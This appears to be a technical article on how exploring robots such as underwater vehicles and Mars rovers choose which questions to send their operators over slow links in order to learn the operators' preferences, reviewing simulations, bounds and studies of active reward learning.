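One test used a simulated agent that builds a machine from three components, each of which comes in three types. The agent can't undo a choice and loses 0.2 for every step until it finishes. It may ask which type the user wants for one component, and the answer arrives two steps later. Averaged over 180 trials, an agent that asked and then waited did worse than one that never asked, because the penalty for waiting outweighed the benefit of the answer. An agent that asked but kept to its original building order did somewhat better than one that never asked, but it sometimes had to skip the most useful question because it would have fitted that component before the reply came. The joint method did best.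 It asked about a component it was unsure of and fitted the others in the meantime.

The same thing can happen to a rover. Suppose it finds an odd rock and has to wait one sol for an answer. A sol of driving is worth 4. A sol at the rock is worth 10 if the scientists want it and nothing otherwise. There is a 25% chance that they want it.

| What the rover does while waiting | First sol | Second sol, on average | Total |
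|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on, so that the answer comes too late | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stays idle at the rock | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Measures soil within reach of the rock | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Asking pays only if the rover has something worthwhile to do that keeps both options open.

The joint method takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to plan for every possible answer from every place it might have reached. Cohn and colleagues reduce this by grouping posteriors with similar average rewards. In their test, 20 groups did nearly as well as all 382 posteriors and took about 30% of the computing time.

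This was one small task with one question and a user who never made mistakes. The method also allows only one unanswered question at a time, while a rover might be waiting for answers to sixty. Planning research more generally has the same gap. *Delayed Observation Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2012) notes that standard models assume observations arrive instantly, and it offers an approximate algorithm for delayed ones.

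### Spending a question or saving it

Whether a robot should save questions for later depends on what limits how many it can ask. Unused operator time on a given sol is lost, as is idle time on an acoustic link. A rover that sends one batch at the end of the sol has already seen all of that sol's candidates, so it can rank them and fill the batch. Battery charge and a fixed mission allowance of data or questions can be saved for later, so asking about a rock today may prevent the robot from asking about a better one next week.

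Suppose a robot has one question left, and the value of asking about each new discovery is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If one more discovery is to come, saving the question is worth 5 on average, so the robot should use it now only if asking is worth more than 5. The threshold is about 6.3 with two discoveries to come and about 7 with three. The robot should therefore start with a high threshold and lower it as fewer discoveries remain.

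A simple rule extends this to several questions. If the robot has q questions left and expects n more discoveries, it asks about the latest one only if it ranks in the top fraction q/n of those seen so far. With 12 questions left, the robot asks about the best fifth if it expects 60 more discoveries and the best four fifths if it expects 15.

The rule uses the past to predict the future, which is risky in exploration. An engineer could therefore keep a separate reserve of questions for images that fit none of the robot's categories. Out of 36 questions, the robot might start with nine in reserve and release one for ordinary use after each ninth of the mission. Nine is a guess that engineers would need to test in simulation with data from earlier missions.

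Saving too many questions is also a mistake, because an early answer can guide all the robot's later choices. If learning that the operator likes reefs brings in two extra interesting images an hour, the answer is worth 14 images with seven hours left but only two with one hour left. So the robot should ask early about terrain it will keep seeing, and use its reserved questions mainly for things it may see only once.

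In the thesis, Cohn suggests another check, which allows a question only if an answer could change the robot's next action. For a distant robot, this has to mean the next action after the answer arrives. The check alone allows too many questions, because a question passes even if only a very unlikely answer would change the action. Cohn would add a threshold on the question's value, but finds it hard to measure the burden of a question on the same scale as the reward. When the robot has a fixed number of questions, it can use the reward it could expect from saving the question for later as a threshold on that scale.

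## What have tests with exploring robots shown?

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution has studied a robot that explores an unfamiliar place, takes photographs, and can send home only some of them. In the group's 2020 simulations, a robot that chose its questions by regret collected up to 17% more interesting images than one that used the next-best rule. Letting the robot adapt its path to the answers made a much larger difference, whichever rule it used to choose questions.

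### Treating the operator's opinion as hidden

Jamieson and colleagues model the mission as a POMDP. Its state consists of the robot's path with the image taken at each point, the label the operator would give each image (1 for "interesting", 0 for "not interesting"), including images the robot never sends, and a list of the images the operator has labelled so far. The robot knows all of this except the labels of images that are not on the list.

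The reward is the number of different places where the robot took an interesting image. Nobody can compute it exactly until the operator has looked at every image after the mission, so the robot has to estimate it during the mission.

To plan, the robot also needs to predict what it will see in places it hasn't visited. It can't predict the exact pixels, but it can predict the semantic representation, because terrain and species usually change gradually across space. Jamieson and colleagues recommend producing this representation with the type of software that builds the scene maps described earlier. This software describes an image by the share of each category in it, so a picture that is 70% sand and 30% coral becomes z = (0.7, 0.3).

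The reward model is a logistic regression, which turns these shares into a probability:

P(interesting | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + c)))

The robot chooses the weights w and the constant c that best fit the labels it has received. It predicts a path's reward by adding up the probabilities for all the new places on the path. Unlike the Bayesian model from the first section, this model keeps one set of weights instead of a probability for every possible set.

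A simple model suits a slow link because the number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories. Jamieson and colleagues expect the number of categories to grow only with the logarithm of the number of images, while labels arrive at a steady rate. For example, if 300 images yield eight categories, 3,000 would yield about 11. A robot that gets one label for every 83 images would have about four labels after 300 images and 36 after 3,000, so the labels would eventually outnumber the categories.

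### How the explorer picks an image

At every step, the robot runs through the same routine:

1. It moves to the next point on its path and takes a picture.
2. It updates its map of categories.
3. If a label has arrived, it refits the reward model.
4. It generates a set of candidate paths, predicts the reward of each and adopts the best one.
5. If it isn't waiting for a label, it chooses an image and sends it to the operator.

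The robot asks one question at a time and keeps exploring while it waits for the answer. It can send any unlabelled picture from the mission, including one it took long ago.

For the last step, Jamieson and colleagues propose a regret rule. The robot takes each unlabelled image in turn and imagines that the operator has called it interesting. It refits the reward model with this imaginary label, finds the best path under the new model, and computes how much better that path is than the current one. It then does the same for "not interesting" and averages the two gains:

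score = Σ over labels y of P(y) × [R_y(best path given y) − R_y(current path)]

Here, P(y) is the robot's predicted probability of label y, and R_y is the predicted reward after refitting with that label. The robot sends the image with the highest score.

In an invented example, the robot can take five more pictures along either a sand path or a reef path. It expects 3.0 interesting pictures on the sand and 2.0 on the reef, so it plans to follow the sand. It has one unlabelled picture of sand and one of reef.

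| Picture it could send | Imagined label | Probability | Sand path after refitting | Reef path after refitting | Gain from changing path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reef | Interesting | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Reef | Not interesting | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sand | Interesting | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sand | Not interesting | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

The reef picture scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the sand picture scores zero, so the robot sends the reef picture. Uncertainty sampling would rank them equally, because probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same entropy.

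In this example, the score equals the value of information as Cohn defines it. The two can differ in practice because the predictions of a refitted logistic model may not average to the current prediction. Like other myopic rules, the regret rule gives every image a score of zero if no single label would change the path.

The rule takes a lot of computation. To choose among 190 unlabelled images, the robot has to refit the model 380 times and choose a path each time. Jamieson and colleagues keep this manageable by comparing only 50 random paths per plan, so the robot scores 19,000 paths for each image it chooses. Their published pseudocode draws new random paths every time it replans, which would mix the value of a label with random differences between the paths. Engineers would do better to follow their formula, which uses one fixed set of paths.

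### The 2020 simulations

Jamieson and colleagues ran two experiments. For the first, they generated 30 artificial maps of 100 by 100 locations, divided each map into irregular patches of different categories, and blended the patches so that every location held a mixture. For the second, they used a large composite photograph of a coral reef near Kahoʻolawe, Hawaii, that experts had annotated.

The researchers simulated the operator's interests in both experiments. For each interest map, they drew a random profile giving the probability that the operator finds each category interesting. If the probability is 0.1 for sand and 0.9 for coral, a location with 70% sand and 30% coral is interesting with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The software then used one random draw per location to decide whether it was interesting. They made 30 of these maps for the reef.

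In every run, the robot started with no labels and moved one location per step for 300 steps. The researchers compared four rules for choosing images: at random, at regular intervals, by information gain and by regret. To simulate a slower link, they made each label take more steps to arrive. They ran 36 trials for every combination of map, rule and delay, or 69,120 runs in all, which implies that they tested eight delays.

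The robot sends one image at a time, so in a 300-step run a delay of ten steps allows about 30 labels and a delay of 100 allows about three. A delay of roughly eight steps would allow 36 labels, the number of photographs sent during the eight-hour dive. But a robot on a real dive may take thousands of pictures, and if it took 3,000, 36 labels would cover 1.2% of them, the same share as three or four labels in a 300-step run.

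| Comparison | Largest gain in reward |
|---|---|
| Regret rule against the next-best rule for choosing images | 17% |
| Adaptive robots against preplanned paths, with very few labels | 29.7% |
| Adaptive robots against preplanned paths, with frequent labels | 230% |

The regret rule matched or beat the other three rules at every delay in both experiments. The choice of rule mattered less when labels came very often, because the operator labelled almost every image anyway, and when they came very rarely, because the robot learned little before the run ended.

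The 17% is the best result from 16 combinations of delay and experiment, so a mission planner should expect less. The comparison with information gain is also limited, because the simulations used a version that measures only how much a label should reduce the uncertainty of the model's prediction for that same image. Unlike the Bayesian version in an earlier section, it uses only one set of weights, so the robot can't distinguish gaps in what it has learned from an operator's mixed feelings. The Bayesian version might have performed closer to the regret rule.

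The much larger gain of 230% comes from learning a reward and replanning the path, compared with following a fixed back-and-forth pattern from the centre of the map towards a corner. The robot's choice of questions contributed little, because the gain occurred when labels were frequent and the rules for choosing them performed almost equally well. A team with limited time for software should therefore get adaptive planning working first and refine its choice of questions later. Jamieson's master's thesis from the same year, *Enabling human-robot cooperation in scientific exploration of bandwidth-limited environments*, also gives the figure of 230%, presumably from the same simulations.

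That figure also depends on how common interesting things are. A robot can collect at most one interesting image per step, so it can beat a preplanned path by 230% only on maps where that path yields an interesting image in at most 30% of its steps. If the preplanned path yielded one in half its steps, no robot could beat it by more than 100%.

The regret rule produced a less accurate reward model than information gain did when the robot's predictions were compared with the true interest map at the end of each run. With the regret rule, the robot collected more reward during the mission, but its predictions were less accurate for parts of the map it had no reason to visit. Jamieson and colleagues therefore recommend using information gain to train a reward model before a mission and regret to choose questions during one.

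### What the simulations leave out

The simulated operator never mislabels an image or changes their mind. The random draws still make the labels somewhat unpredictable, so two identical patches of coral can get different ones. If the operator finds 70% of coral pictures interesting, the other 30% will mislead the robot about coral. But a tired scientist, or two scientists who disagree, would cause a different kind of error.

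In these simulations, the robot also receives the true mixture of categories at each place, so its vision software can't confuse two species or put them into one category. The operator's interest depends only on those categories, so the semantic representation always contains the information the robot needs. A category can therefore never be too broad for the operator's interests, although this is one of the likelier ways for such a system to fail at sea.

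With binary labels, the hundredth picture of the same kind of coral counts as much as the first, as long as the robot takes it at a new location. A robot can therefore earn a high score by staying in a large patch of a popular category, even though a biologist might prefer ten pictures of it and a look at the next reef. Jamieson and colleagues list other kinds of reward, more realistic simulations and field deployments among their next steps.

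Asking carries no penalty in these simulations. The robot sends another image whenever it isn't waiting for a label, so it never has to decide whether to save a question for later. The simulations therefore don't test the reserves and thresholds discussed at the end of the last section.

The tests also tie the number of labels to the delay, so a robot that waits 100 steps for each label gets only three. This resembles an acoustic link, where each photograph takes a long time to send. A Mars rover's 60 answers instead come late but all at once. The 17% isn't a forecast for a rover, because the tests didn't include answers that arrive in batches.

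Even so, in a 2021 paper on space exploration, Jamieson and colleagues use these results to argue that the same approach would suit planetary robots. They call the simulations "ocean exploration analog experiments". Readers could easily mistake this for a trial at sea, because in space research an analog is usually a field test at a place on Earth that resembles another planet.

The 2021 paper proposes plotting how well a system achieves its scientific goals at each bandwidth, rather than ranking robots by how much they can do without people, as engineers often do. A remotely controlled robot gets worse as bandwidth falls, while a robot that follows fixed waypoints performs the same at any bandwidth. A robot that learns from questions should match the waypoint robot when it can ask almost nothing and improve as bandwidth rises. The 2020 simulations fit this pattern, although the adaptive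 robots already did better than fixed paths with very few labels.

### Looking further than one label

The regret rule is myopic. *Finding the Optimal Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off Online through Bayesian Risk Estimation and Minimization* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar) proposes a way to avoid this without planning for every possible series of answers.

Their method starts from the best fixed plan, the one the agent would follow if it could learn nothing more. For each action, the agent computes the reward it would expect to lose by taking that action next instead of following the plan. It subtracts the value of what it would learn from the action, then takes the action with the lowest result. The model can also include a fixed budget that each action partly uses up, so engineers could add the limit on transmissions that the 2020 simulations lacked.

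The one-step calculation used so far is still myopic, as the researchers show with a problem called apple tasting. An agent can choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability θ and lets the agent see the result. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − θ, but the agent doesn't see the result. The agent currently estimates θ at 0.25, so it prefers the second action. Trying the first action once would change its estimate to 0.4 if it got the reward and to 0.2 if it didn't. Both are below 0.5, so one trial can't change the plan and the calculation gives it no value. The agent keeps choosing the second action, even if θ is 0.9.

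Three successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.57 and change the plan. The agent gives three successes a probability of 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5%, which may justify a few trials if it has hundreds of decisions ahead.

To capture this, the method computes a second value for each action. It calculates how much reward the agent expects to lose because it doesn't know θ, and how much this loss would fall if the estimate of θ stayed the same but became more precise by the amount one more observation typically adds. This second value is above zero for at least one action as long as the uncertainty matters and the available actions can eventually resolve it. The agent uses the larger of the two values. In the apple-tasting problem, the first action now has some value, so the agent may try it.

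The researchers prove that the agent will find the best policy if it can take enough actions and those actions can reveal what it needs to know. This guarantee is of little use to a robot that can ask only 36 questions. The second value also relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only after many observations. In the paper's experiments, none of which involved a robot, the method performed as well as or better than leading alternatives on standard learning problems, such as setting prices and choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. One experiment simulated a clinical trial with 423 patients, which provided more than ten times as many answers as the dive allows.

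Jamieson's 2024 doctoral thesis applies a risk-based algorithm to underwater exploration. The algorithm is probably this method or closely based on it, since it comes from the same researchers and also aims to avoid myopia. The robots use the supervisor's responses to images to learn how densely targets occur in each category of their map. The supervisor doesn't have to name the targets or provide examples before the dive. If one category averages one sponge in every five images and another averages one in fifty, the robots can concentrate on the first.

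The algorithm is meant to learn these densities with as few questions as possible. The thesis combines it with a new reward model and a new path planner. In simulations on maps of real coral reefs, robots using the new model and planner found 25% to 75% more targets than baseline surveys.

This is better evidence than the 2020 simulations in one respect, because the targets were real and ecologically meaningful, and their distribution came from nature instead of random draws. A target could be rare or clustered in ways that the robot's categories didn't capture, and the robots still did better than the baseline. But the 25% to 75% gain compares the combined system with ordinary surveys, so it doesn't show how much came from better questions. Given the 2020 results, a reasonable guess is that most of it came from the planner. The maps, targets and baselines also differ, so a percentage below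 230% doesn't mean that the newer system is worse.

The thesis also addresses two practical obstacles. Water distorts colours, which makes it harder for vision software to recognise the same species at different distances. A program called DeepSeeColor corrects the colours in up to 60 images per second, fast enough to use during a dive. Robots that learn their own categories have no common names for them, so "category 5" on one robot may be "category 2" on another. A matching algorithm lets them combine their maps, with quality scores 20% to 60% higher than those of other methods.

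Jamieson and colleagues argued in 2021 that robots exploring together should share the operator's answers. Once the matching algorithm has paired up the robots' categories, one label about a kind of coral could guide the whole team, so the algorithm may be important when the link is slow. Three robots sharing an operator who could give 36 answers wouldn't have to split them into 12 each, though they would need to exchange maps over the same kind of slow acoustic link.

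### Searching from one labelled image

In more recent work from the group, *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling*, Chen, Manderson and colleagues (2026) study how well a robot can search for one species of coral with a single label. An operator finds an example and clicks on a few small patches of the image that show the species. The robot then searches on its own and asks no questions.

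DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without human labels, makes this possible. It divides each photograph into 1,369 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. The robot compares these lists with those of the patches the operator selected. If a patch is similar enough, the robot counts it as the target species, and the number of such patches is the image's score.

On its own, this score is a poor guide because the coral is rare. Most pictures contain none, so the score is zero in every direction and the robot has to wander at random. Chen and colleagues therefore let it follow the coral's usual surroundings as well, such as the texture of the seabed and neighbouring organisms. The robot stores 25 random patches of background from the labelled image. Whenever it later finds a picture with enough coral, it adds 25 more, dropping the oldest once it has 200. It can then move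 towards places that resemble the coral's habitat before it has seen any coral there.

The researchers tested this on about 4,000 photographs that an underwater vehicle took in March 2024 at two reef sites in the U.S. Virgin Islands, each 20 by 20 metres. They matched every photograph to its position on the reef and simulated a robot that moved at each step to the neighbouring cell with the highest score. For each method, they ran 100 trials from random starting points and measured how much of the hand-labelled coral the robot had photographed.

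Combining the target with its surroundings worked best for all three species at both sites. It beat following the target alone and a model trained to recognise the hard seabed on which corals usually grow. This suggests that the robot had learned something more specific than that corals grow on rock.

At one site, the robot photographed 75% of the sea fans in half the time that a back-and-forth survey needed to cover the whole area. The full survey finds all of the sea fans, so on average it would have found about half of them by the halfway point and 75% after three quarters of its time. The robot therefore took roughly a third less time to find 75% of them.

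The operator's clicks define what is valuable, and the robot adds a second reward for places that tend to lead to it. If the robot scored only the surroundings, it could spend its dive photographing promising habitat with no coral in it. Scoring the coral too rewards the robot for moving towards the coral once it appears.

After the first contact, the robot would need to send only one photograph, and the operator could reply with the numbers of five patches in 55 bits. But Chen and colleagues have the operator steer the vehicle until a target comes into view, which requires far more video or pictures than a slow acoustic link can carry. Without a faster link or a tether, the robot would have to find that first example by sending selected photographs, which would again require a rule for choosing them. The robot also can't detect changes in the operator's interests after the first label, whereas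 the robots in Jamieson's doctoral thesis keep asking the operator questions.

### How much has happened outside a simulation

The tests have become more realistic since 2020, but all of them simulate the robot's movement.

| Test | Place | What counts as interesting | Messages from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and colleagues, first experiment | Artificial maps | Random profiles | A label for each image sent |
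| Jamieson and colleagues, second experiment | Annotated photograph of a real reef | Random profiles | A label for each image sent |
| Jamieson, doctoral thesis | Maps of real reefs | Real targets | Responses to a small number of images |
| Chen and colleagues | Photographs from an underwater vehicle | Three coral species | A few clicks on one image |

A moving vehicle would add difficulties that replayed photographs can't reproduce. Currents push it off its path, its estimate of its position drifts, and it may record a place it has already visited as new. If it assigns a label to the wrong part of its map, it can go to the wrong reef even after learning the correct preference.

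Engineers have tried parts of such a system on real vehicles. The tank test of scene maps described earlier used a small underwater robot, but scientists did not yet assign values to the categories. *Co-Multi-Robotic Exploration of the Benthic Seafloor* (Girdhar and Claus, 2020) summarises the research project that funded the 2020 simulations. It lists tank tests and field trials, and includes a plan to transfer the technology to Sentry, an underwater vehicle belonging to a national deep-sea research facility in the United States. It gives no results and doesn't specify whether the robot in the field trials asked an operator anything.

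Robots on land have come closer to a full test of the planning half. Jamieson and colleagues describe 2017 work by Akash Arora, Robert Fitch and Salah Sukkarieh, in which a stand-in for a Mars rover planned a route to scientifically valuable observations without human oversight. Experts had specified how geological features relate to each other and to the mission's aims, so the rover could predict the value of a route, but it didn't learn that value from questions.

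Ratner proposed a trial joining the two halves on a planetary rover such as K-REX, but the proposal gives no evidence that the trial took place.

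## How does the learned reward improve with more questions?

A robot learns a lot from the operator's first few answers and less from each later one. How well it learns the reward from a given number of questions depends on how many unknown weights its reward model has, how often the operator answers correctly, and whether the model includes everything the operator cares about.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

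Suppose each of d reward weights lies between 0 and 1, and the robot wants to narrow each one to an interval of width ε. There are 1/ε intervals for each weight, so there are (1/ε)^d combinations. A series of m yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^m ways, so the robot can tell all the combinations apart only if

2^m ≥ (1/ε)^d, which means m ≥ d · log₂(1/ε)

With eight weights and intervals of width 0.1, there are 100 million combinations. The formula gives 26.6, so the robot needs at least 27 answers. No rule for choosing questions can reduce this number unless the robot starts with some information about the weights.

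The minimum number of answers rises if the operator makes mistakes. If the operator is right with probability p on every question, an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy used earlier for uncertainty sampling. At p = 90%, an answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so the robot needs at least 51 answers to be nearly sure of all eight weights.

We can use the same arithmetic to find how precisely a fixed number of answers can determine the weights. At 90% accuracy, the 36 answers from the eight-hour dive carry at most 19 bits, which is enough to narrow five weights, but not six, to intervals 0.1 wide. With eight weights, the same answers can at best narrow each one to an interval about 0.19 wide. The rover's 60 answers, at the same accuracy, carry at most 32 bits, which is enough to narrow nine weights to intervals 0.1 wide.

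A robot that only has to pick a plan may need far fewer answers. Since log₂ 50 is 5.6, six perfect answers can identify the best of 50 plans. If answers are 90% accurate, the minimum is 11. Six answers are enough only if each question splits the remaining plans into two nearly equal groups, and the robot normally needs each answer before it asks the next question.

Comparisons of two plans often fall short of this. If the plans had nothing in common, each answer would rule out only the worse plan, and the rover would need 49 comparisons. Shared features can make a comparison much more useful. Suppose the 50 plans differ only in how long the rover stays at a rock, and the scientists' satisfaction rises up to some ideal time and then falls. With the plans ordered from shortest to longest stay, the rover can ask whether the 25th or the 26th is better to learn which half contains the best plan.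 Six such comparisons are enough to find it.

The robot's list of possible questions may also lack a useful comparison. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) taught a robot arm to carry a knife through a kitchen, using comparisons between trajectories from a prepared set. Few of those trajectories stayed clear of both the stove and a cat, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two. When the initial demonstrations had neglected the cat, a robot that chose ten questions by ordinary information gain still carried the knife too close to the cat.

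Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, address a shortage of good questions by inventing environments. Their method draws several likely sets of weights, keeps the most different ones and plans the best path under each. It then picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in imaginary environments, for instance with gravel in place of grass, and keeps the environment that yields the most informative pair. Tung and colleagues report that the method learns more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods. An operator could compare routes in these environments without a photograph if the terrain is familiar.

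Even with good questions available, the robot will rarely reach the minimum. *APReL* notes that finding the best adaptive series of questions is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time.

### Why later answers teach less

To halve the remaining possibilities, the robot compares two options that look about equally good under its current estimate. As the estimate improves, the two options become about equally good to the operator as well, and the answer comes closer to a coin toss. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 gives these figures when the robot has no idea which option is better:

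| Difference in true reward | Chance of a correct answer | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 bits |

Each time the difference halves, the information drops to about a third or less. The robot can slow this decline by asking about larger amounts. If it asks for a comparison between ten days of driving and ten days of pictures, the same error in the weights makes a larger difference in reward than it would for one day of each.

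Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, plotted such a curve for 30 simulated users of assistive robots. The robot had to learn which outcomes its control settings would produce in a particular person and, at the same time, how that person valued those outcomes. They used eight outcomes and measured how often the learned reward predicted the wrong preference on new pairs.

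Park and Collins's rule for choosing questions brought this error down to 10% after about 413 questions. Choosing by information gain took 563 questions, and choosing at random took 958. After 1,000 questions, the error under their rule was still 6.9%, so nearly 600 more questions had lowered it by only about three percentage points. They fit the error with a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the number of questions lowers the error by about the same number of points. This curve can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually fall below zero.

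Most of those questions went toward ranking options with similar rewards. On pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same method reached 10% error after about 50 questions. This result is more encouraging for a rover with 60 answers, if it only has to avoid clearly worse plans.

### The ceiling that questions cannot lift

Suppose the scientists prefer pictures of layered rock to pictures of loose stones, but the rover's features only count pictures. Two plans with the same count and the same distance then get the same reward whatever the weights, so the rover can only guess which the scientists prefer. If a fifth of all comparisons are like this, the rover guesses wrong on half of them, or a tenth of all comparisons, however many questions it asks. Further answers still narrow its posterior, so it becomes more confident in weights that fit no better than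 before.

When Park and Collins hid some of the relevant outcomes from the robot, the error rose sharply. Giving it irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. This makes sense because a robot can use questions to learn that an unnecessary weight is close to zero, but it has no weight to adjust for a missing feature. Park and Collins advise engineers to keep any feature that is moderately likely to matter, but not to add every measurement they can take.

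The form of the reward model can also limit how much the learned reward improves. When the simulated people had curved, interacting preferences, a linear model stopped improving before its error fell to 10%. A Gaussian process, which is more flexible, continued to improve.

The questions can also limit what the robot learns. Merker and colleagues tried asking people to concentrate on the feature the robot was unsure about. In simulation, the simulated person then ignored every other feature. When the researchers added this instruction to the standard method, the learned reward levelled off below what the method achieved without it. The answers taught the robot about the named feature but not how to weigh it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, though they have not tested when to do so.

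### What fewer dimensions save and what they hide

The minimum number of answers grows in proportion to the number of weights. If the answers are perfect, cutting eight weights to four lowers the minimum from 27 to 14. The underwater explorers in the last section need fewer answers when they describe an image by a few categories instead of its pixels.

PreferenceEKF, the method for neural networks from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, similarly tracked only 200 directions in a network with over 4,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. Sixty answers still can't provide even one bit per direction, but the method predicted new answers as well as or better than four alternatives on 12 simulated control tasks. Presumably many of the 200 directions hardly affect the predictions, and an initial set of comparisons had already given the network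 a rough estimate of the reward.

Those initial comparisons are also a weak point, because the 200 directions they yield stay fixed. If none of the comparisons involved layered rock, later answers might not change the reward the network assigns to it. Zhou and Bıyık, who developed the method, warn that the reduction could lose information, amplify biases or neglect minority preferences. Engineers can instead choose the directions at random, which removes the dependence on early data. In a test on one walking task, random directions worked as well as those from the comparisons only when there were more of them.

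Careful choice of questions doesn't reliably make up for having many dimensions. In Park and Collins's simulations, choosing questions by information gain took fewer questions than choosing at random when there were few outcomes, but more with the largest number of outcomes they tested. They suspect that the method focused on disagreements between possible rewards in regions where the robot had little data.

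A team that can ask only a few dozen questions therefore has to keep its feature list short and watch for signs that the list is too short. One sign would be that the operator repeatedly contradicts the robot's high-confidence predictions. Adding a feature would then help more than asking another question.

### Asking only when learning stalls

Diminishing returns suggest that a robot should stop asking while it is doing well. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) proposes such a rule, SPARQ. At each step the robot estimates its progress, for example from its recent rewards or its distance from the goal. It asks for help if its progress has worsened by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, provided it has budget left and has waited long enough since its last question. The helper replies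 with a better action, which the robot carries out.

In tests of SPARQ, a simulated UR5 robot arm learned to pick up a cube placed at random positions on a table. Each version of the robot trained for 50,000 steps.

| When the robot asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
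| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ used half as many questions as constant asking, but random asking worked equally well with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task being so simple that help is about equally useful at any moment. They expect SPARQ to have an advantage in harder tasks but leave that to future work.

The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when the budget is tight, because the budget never ran out. Even the robot that asked at every step used only about a quarter of it. That robot needed 1.33 questions per success, so its attempts must have lasted only one or two steps on average.

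SPARQ doesn't learn a reward model either. Its arm receives a reward for grasping the cube, so it can measure its own progress. A robot that is still learning what its operators want can't do that, but it could predict each answer before it arrives and record how accurate the prediction was. If its predictions stopped improving, it would have to work out whether it had asked too few questions or its model lacked a feature, because more questions would help only in the first case.

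### Why the published curves don't line up

Three studies from 2026 plot the quality of a learned reward against the number of questions.

| Study | What the reward depends on | Questions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merker and colleagues | Eight features of a robot arm's path, four of them relevant | Main gains within 10 | True reward of the 20 trajectories that the robot ranks highest | A better starting estimate raised the score by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10 |
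| Park and Collins | Eight outcomes for the person, combined in a curved function | Up to 1,000 | Wrong predictions on new pairs | 10% after about 413, or about 50 on clearer pairs |
| *Subspace Inference* | A neural network tracked along 200 directions | 60 | Probability that the model gives to new answers | As good as or better than four other methods |

A planner can't use this table to decide how many questions to allow, because the studies measure different things. Merker and colleagues score the trajectories the robot would choose, so their robot can score well while still misjudging many close pairs. Park and Collins count those misjudgements, and their two figures differ by a factor of eight depending on how close the test pairs are. In the third study, robots trained with the rewards from all five active methods ended up performing about equally well, although the rewards differed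 in how well they predicted new answers.

The methods also start with different information. Merker and colleagues begin with ten demonstrations, and the percentages in their row compare two robots that both had those demonstrations. PreferenceEKF normally begins with a small set of comparisons. Park and Collins's robot has no demonstrations, and it also uses each question to learn how a person's body responds to the machine. Park and Collins estimate that each question takes two minutes, so 413 questions would take almost 14 hours.

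Software answered the questions behind all these curves. None of the studies included a slow link, so the 2020 ocean simulations, which varied how often labels arrived, are still the closest thing to a curve for an exploring robot.

### Repeating a question or asking a new one

The 90% accuracy used above is a guess, and there is little evidence for a better figure. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies and cite only two of them for measuring whether people's feedback was correct. They add that the noise level depends on the question's format and the options offered, so a mission would have to test its own questions on its own scientists.

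If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, the rover in the 50-plan example has only a 53% chance of getting six correct answers in a row. If the mistakes are independent, it could ask each question several times and use the majority answer.

| Times it asks each question | Total answers | Chance that one majority is right | Chance that all six are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 90% | 53% |
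| 3 | 18 | 97% | 84% |
| 5 | 30 | 99% | 95% |

Repeating a question is a wasteful way to use answers. If the robot begins with no idea of the answer, asking once gives it 0.53 bits, asking again adds 0.21, and asking a third time adds 0.12. Each new question that splits the remaining possibilities equally gives 0.53 bits. The robot usually does better to ask new questions that overlap with the old ones, because their answers can expose earlier mistakes and also narrow the reward further. Repeating a question is more useful when the robot is about to do something it can't undo, or when no new question is nearly as informative.

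On an acoustic link, however, repeating a question can add very little traffic. The operators already have the photograph, so a second opinion on it takes a few bits instead of 800,000. If three people label each of the 36 photographs from the dive, the labels can carry up to 31 bits of information instead of 19. The 108 answers would be well within the 480 that an attentive operator could give during the dive. On Mars, where the operators' time is the limit, a repeated question takes as much of that time as a new one.

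Wrong answers matter more when the robot can ask only a few questions, because there are fewer correct answers to outweigh them. If the robot assumes 90% accuracy, each correct answer about a particular choice multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, one wrong answer out of three leaves the odds at only 9 to 1, compared with almost 400 million to 1 for one wrong answer out of 11. If the robot chooses its questions one at a time, a wrong answer can also waste the next few questions, as in the search for the longest detour.

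How much a mistake matters also depends on what caused it. Park and Collins's simulated people chose the worse option 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02, but only 0.23% of the time when they differed by 0.08. Such mistakes are common mainly where the wrong choice loses little reward. A scientist who misreads a dark photograph, however, can be wrong about something important and is likely to repeat the error if asked again, so the robot should send such a question to a different scientist.

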